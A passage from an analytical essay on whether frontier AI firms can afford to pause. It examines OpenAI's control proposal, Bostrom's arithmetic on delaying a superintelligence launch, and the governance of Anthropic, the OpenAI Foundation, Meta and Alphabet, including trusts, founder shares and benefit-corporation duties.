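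A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and it asks every frontier firm to be willing to say the same. OpenAI also said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

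OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and will publish its own figures. Diario TI points out that the proposal names no one to check the limits and sets no penalty for breaking them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

Publishing such figures could help or do harm. In the race model, rivals who can see each other's abilities are often more reckless. But no one can keep an agreement on limits without knowing who has reached them, and an agreement would free the firms from the race. The figures are therefore most likely to do harm if the companies publish them and then fail to agree.

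### Haste for the sake of people now alive

A firm might also refuse to wait because more people would die if it did. About 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might cure many of the diseases that kill them. Amodei has written that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

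Bostrom's conclusion that living people should accept very high risks comes from comparing a launch now with no launch. The more realistic question is whether to wait another year while safety research reduces the danger. He treats an average of 40 remaining years as a constant 2.5% yearly chance of dying, so 2.5% of people would die during a year's wait and miss their chance of a 1,400-year life. If a launch today carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, then by his formula waiting is better only while safety work cuts that risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points a year.

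That figure seems too high. A 2.5% death rate would mean 205 million deaths a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year. Most people's risk of dying is low now and will rise as they age, so a constant rate exaggerates how many would die during a short wait. With the actual death rate, a cut of about 0.6 points a year would be enough to justify waiting.

Counting future people changes the answer much more. Suppose the planet supports the same number of people whether or not their lives get longer. Someone who dies during the wait loses a very long life, but other people will be born and live those years instead. If we count everybody equally, humanity then loses at most one year of its better future by waiting a year, but loses all of it by going extinct. The table shows how much a year of safety work must cut a 10% risk to be worth the wait.

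| Whose lives count | Cut in risk that justifies a year's wait |
|---|---|
| People now alive, with Bostrom's 2.5% death rate | 2.2 points |
| People now alive, with the actual death rate | 0.6 points |
| Everyone, if humanity would otherwise last 450 years | 0.2 points |
| Everyone, if it would otherwise last 10,000 years | 0.01 points |

The last two rows omit a risk that should worry even people who care only about humanity's survival. Waiting leaves the world exposed to engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might reduce. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which it is time to launch once another year of safety work would lower the risk from AI by no more than the other dangers add. If those dangers amount to 20% a century, they add about 0.2 percentage points a year, so even the most patient planner would eventually launch.

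Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, rejects Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so he is unlikely to be neglecting the interests of older people. Bostrom told other critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance "all-things-considered", but he thinks it might still be one of several ethical views weighed together in a "moral parliament". Bostrom planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside and says he may never complete it.

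That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it means nobody can use its numbers alone to justify a launch. Even the living want things that a count of life-years omits, such as good lives for their children or a world that continues after they die. They also disagree, since the old and the sick gain most from an early launch and the young have more time to wait. And in the formula, as in Jones's models, a risk of extinction counts as no worse than the certain death of the same share of humanity.

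When Bostrom allows for different stages of research, he usually recommends moving quickly at first and then pausing for months or a few years once the powerful system exists, because researchers will learn most by studying it. Amodei's remark about the weak models of 2023 relies on the same idea. But a pause costs a firm most at that stage, because it would have a finished product it could not sell and rivals a few months behind.

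A firm cannot easily argue both that a pause would delay cures for patients and that someone else would build the technology anyway. If its rivals would build the same AI a few months later, a pause would delay the cures by only those few months. If a pause would delay them by years, rivals could not soon replace the firm, and the pause would also give everyone years to make the technology safer.

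## Charters, trusts and founder control as ways to lengthen the horizon

Competition limits how long a company can wait, but people inside it still decide whether to wait that long. At most listed companies, shareholders elect those people. Some companies, including the two leading AI firms, have used charters, special shares and trusts to weaken shareholders' control over who decides. This could make a company more patient if investors were making it impatient, but it could also give power to people who are no more careful than the investors were.

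### A company that never dies

*The Perpetual Corporation*, a 2012 article by the legal scholar Andrew Schwartz, gives a reason to expect any corporation to be patient. *Ethics of the Far Future* (2021) uses the article to argue that people who care about distant generations need not oppose capitalism. Investors discount later money partly because they may die before it arrives, a reason that doesn't apply to a corporation. The law lets a corporation exist indefinitely, and the corporation owns its assets, so a shareholder who dies or loses patience cannot withdraw her share of them. A corporation can therefore rationally set its pure time preference at zero and back projects that will be finished after its present shareholders have died.

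The argument also applies to externalities. Future people cannot bargain with companies today, but a company that expects to exist in 2126 can expect to share the world with them, and it has influence now. If enough companies planned that far ahead, they would object to damage that would later harm their own businesses.

Investors' deaths probably explain little of the discount rates that companies use, because a 70-year-old shareholder can sell to a 30-year-old at a price that reflects future profits. *Ethics of the Far Future* itself uses this point to show that mortal investors would accept such companies. If pure impatience accounted for 1.5 points of an 8.4% cost of capital, which is a generous assumption, removing it would raise the present value of the leaking site's $10 billion bill in year thirty from $890 million to $1.35 billion. An immortal company must still offer its investors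 what they could earn elsewhere at the same risk, and it can still become insolvent.

The argument about externalities is weaker still, because a perpetual company has a stake in its own future profits and not in the health of the people living nearby. In the case of the polluted aquifer, patience made it more valuable to keep polluting. A better candidate for limiting such harm is the "universal investor", an idea the paper takes from Ellen Quigley. This is a large fund that owns a slice of nearly every company, so it loses money when one of them damages the others. Suppose a company saves $100 million by polluting, which costs other listed companies $120 million and local people $180 million in harm to their health. A fund that owns 5% of every listed company gains $5 million and loses $6 million, so it should object. If the damage to other companies were only $80 million, the fund would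 lose only $4 million and would let the pollution continue, because it bears none of the $180 million cost to local people.

### The next generation and the ones after it

Esade's *Why firms are unable to think about future generations* summarises a paper by Daniel Arenas and Pablo Rodrigo on why managers find it hard to accept a duty to future people. Business ethics usually concerns what a company owes its stakeholders, and it is doubtful whether people who don't yet exist can be stakeholders. Motivation also weakens the further away those people are in time. Arenas asks how anyone could expect managers to take account of obligations to people living in the year 3415.

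He and Rodrigo recommend that companies think about the next generations instead, meaning those that overlap with ours or come soon after it. They see four sources of motivation:

- Staff who value a company's identity want successors who can carry on its projects.
- Former managers want to look back on their careers without shame.
- Customers and workers would not willingly help a company that was harming their own children.
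- People who have benefited from earlier generations, and cannot repay them, may feel they should do as much for later ones.

The first two could lead a manager to protect the company at the expense of the town. The third is more promising, but it depends on people finding out, which took decades in DuPont's case. It also extends only to grandchildren, so it does nothing for someone who drinks from the aquifer in 2150.

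For human extinction the short reach matters much less, since a manager's own children would be among the victims.

### Protecting boards from shareholders

Companies have two common ways to insulate their managers from shareholder pressure. With a staggered board, shareholders elect a third of the directors each year, so a hostile bidder needs two annual elections to win a majority. Dual-class shares give some holders, usually the founders, more voting power than their share of the equity.

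In Stein's model, a staggered board could help by making it less likely that a takeover forces managers to sell their shares. With the earlier illustrative numbers, reducing the yearly chance of such a forced sale from 5% to 1% lowers the return managers demand on hidden spending from 48% to 16%.

Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School made the best-known case against insulating boards from shareholders in *The Myth That Insulating Boards Serves Long-Term Value* (2013). He argues that even if investors are sometimes short-sighted, reducing their power doesn't necessarily help companies, because it also protects lazy or mistaken managers. He also notes that companies' operating performance did not decline in the five years after activist hedge funds bought stakes and pressed for changes, although critics accuse these funds of stripping companies for quick gains.

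Studies of changes in the law disagree on whether protecting managers from takeovers makes them invest for the long term. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan found that after American states made hostile takeovers harder in the 1980s, protected managers paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and built fewer new ones, and productivity fell. These managers seem to have used their protection to make their jobs easier rather than to plan further ahead. Massachusetts imposed staggered boards on its companies in 1990 to save one of them from a British bidder. Daines, Li and Wang found that investment in research and equipment then rose, along with patents and market value, mainly at innovative companies.

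The two results are compatible if insulation helps companies whose projects investors find hard to judge and does little for other companies. Frontier AI firms are closer to the first kind, although investors have been eager to fund their research.

Stock returns are less useful evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders with the best prospects can most easily persuade investors to accept weak voting rights, so those prospects may explain both the share structure and the returns. High returns are also weak evidence that a company spent more on distant projects.

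All of this research is about how insulation affects the company and its shareholders. A board free from quarterly pressure might still push costs onto other people, and do so for thirty years instead of three.

### What a benefit corporation has to balance

Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are both legally based, lets a company register as a public benefit corporation. Directors of these corporations, including Anthropic's, must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects.

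The benefit corporation form clearly permits directors to give up profit for the sake of future people. Ordinary directors also have wide freedom to do so, provided they can say that a decision serves shareholders in the long run. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, because its founders openly wanted to protect the site's culture rather than its shareholders' wealth. A benefit corporation's directors can admit to such a motive. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes Anthropic's warning that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". The warning also makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they were not told.

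The obligation is much weaker than the permission. The law sets no weights for the three interests, and it protects any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless nobody of sound judgment would have made it. A board that briefly considered people in 2100 and launched anyway would therefore be very hard to fault.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so someone living next to a data centre has no standing, and neither does anyone who speaks for future people. At a listed company, the shareholders suing need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, which at Anthropic's offer price of $83 means about 24,000 shares. They will more often want to complain that the directors gave up too much profit than too little. Since 2020, a company has also been able to drop the status with board approval and a simple majority of votes, unless its charter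 sets a higher bar.

HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Investors don't seem to expect the cost to be high. Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) that Anthropic's status might lead some investors to mark the stock down, but the stock opened 34% above the offer price. Some buyers may just have wanted a stake in a leading AI firm on any terms.

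### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic adds two special shares to the balancing duty. Each is a single share with no claim on the company's profits.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T share, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust has five seats, and in October 2026 its four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They cannot dismiss the chief executive except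 through the directors they elect.

The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board depends on a seat it does not fully control. Its trustees elect three of the seven directors on their own, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have most of the votes, elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. HeadTopics expects the founders to control the committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on it. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on nominating committees, but it exempts companies that one party controls, and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust elects most of the board.

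If the Trust and the founders disagreed about launching a dangerous model, the founders could keep the seventh seat empty and the board might split three against three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the IPO. If that rule still applies, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would settle the vote in the founders' favor.

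Anthropic's seven co-founders hold its Class F share through a company of their own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of them can decide and the chief executive cannot decide alone. If they don't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the public shareholders.

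thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote on such special matters through a further class of shares, Class E, and their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This may favour people who joined for the mission. The agreement that governs the Trust itself is not public, so outsiders cannot check what the trustees owe to whom. They may certainly consider people not yet born, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they must.

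The Class F share lapses once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that a 450-day transition follows, after which the company takes the share back for nothing. The Class T share has no expiry date, so the Trust should outlast the founders' control, and a staggered board will then make a hostile takeover harder. thezvi expects the Trust to run the company at that point, but he considers it a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Amodei expects some of the gravest dangers within a year or so, and if he is right, the founders rather than the Trust will be in charge when those dangers arrive.

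Anthropic's founders together own about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If the whole industry waited a year, Anthropic's owners would lose about $155 billion, of which the founders would bear about $15 billion. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so the founders' own loss would be about $3 billion. They can therefore afford to be patient, while other people bear most of the loss. Critics of dual-class shares usually object that a controller with a small stake can pursue his own wishes at little cost to himself, but here the public may want that, provided that the founders wish for safety. The pledge does little to change their other motives, such as the belief that a rival would do worse.

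Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The fund exists, unlike most compensation funds that economists imagine, but it isn't reserved for people whom Anthropic harms. Because it is made up of the company's own shares, it would also lose most of its value after a disaster that ruined the company.

### The OpenAI Foundation

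OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its early structure went further than Anthropic's. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. In November 2023 they fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying they had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return, and he was reinstated five days later. Two of the three directors who had fired him resigned.

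The directors had every legal power they needed, but they could not run the company without its staff and its main investor. A trust that tried to stop a launch at Anthropic could face the same problem, because the company's employees also own shares and can already sell some of them.

In October 2025, after negotiating terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and one of its committees can stop the release of a model on safety grounds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must disregard shareholders' profits and consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

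On paper this is stronger than Anthropic's duty, because directors don't have to balance the mission against anything else on those questions. State officials can also hold OpenAI to the agreement, whereas only shareholders can enforce Anthropic's duty to balance. But OpenAI's mission is no clearer about later generations than Anthropic's purpose is, and a director could honestly believe that a quick launch serves the mission best.

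The Foundation is also less independent of its company than Anthropic's trustees are. It began with about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, so its charitable budget grows with the company's value, and its board initially had almost the same members as the company's. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement if its structure got in the way of a good IPO price.

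The table compares these arrangements with ordinary founder control.

| Arrangement | Who decides | May they give up profit for later people? | Must they? | Who can override them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit corporation alone | Directors | Yes | They must balance, but no rule sets the weights | Shareholders, by electing new directors |
| Anthropic's Trust | Trustees, through the directors they elect | Yes | Unknown, because the agreement is private | Founders and employees together |
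| Anthropic's Class F share | A majority of the founders | Yes | No | Nobody on ordinary shareholder votes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its board | Yes | On safety, the mission comes first | Attorneys general can enforce the terms, and in 2023 staff and investors prevailed |
| Meta and Alphabet | Founders with most of the votes | Yes, if they can defend it as good for shareholders | No | Nobody on ordinary shareholder votes |

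### Founders who already have control

Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a narrow majority at Alphabet, Google's parent. Neither company has a trust or a public purpose in its charter, so they show what founder control does by itself.

Founder control seems to make founders patient about profit. Meta's virtual-reality division lost more than $60 billion between 2020 and 2024. Zuckerberg kept funding it even after Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, a fall after which most chief executives would have lost their jobs. Google started work on self-driving cars in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public eleven years later.

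The record on harm is worse. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. According to The Straits Times, it had spent years resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. The settlement does not prove that the activists were right about everything. But these children were alive and their parents could vote and sue, so Meta's conduct gives little reason to expect more care for future people, who can do neither.

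Alphabet's record is mixed. Google has voluntarily bought a great deal of clean electricity, the kind of spending one would hope for from patient owners. But when the founders' long-term bet on AI conflicted with protecting the climate, the company put AI first. In 2024 Google reported that its greenhouse gas emissions had risen by 48% in four years, largely because of its data centres.

Anthropic differs from both because the seven founders who control it left another company partly over safety and have promised most of their wealth to charity. That is a reason to trust these founders more, but it doesn't extend to founder control in general. At Meta, shareholders pressed the company about harm, and Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat them. If Anthropic's public shareholders decide the company is being reckless, they will not be able to outvote its founders either.
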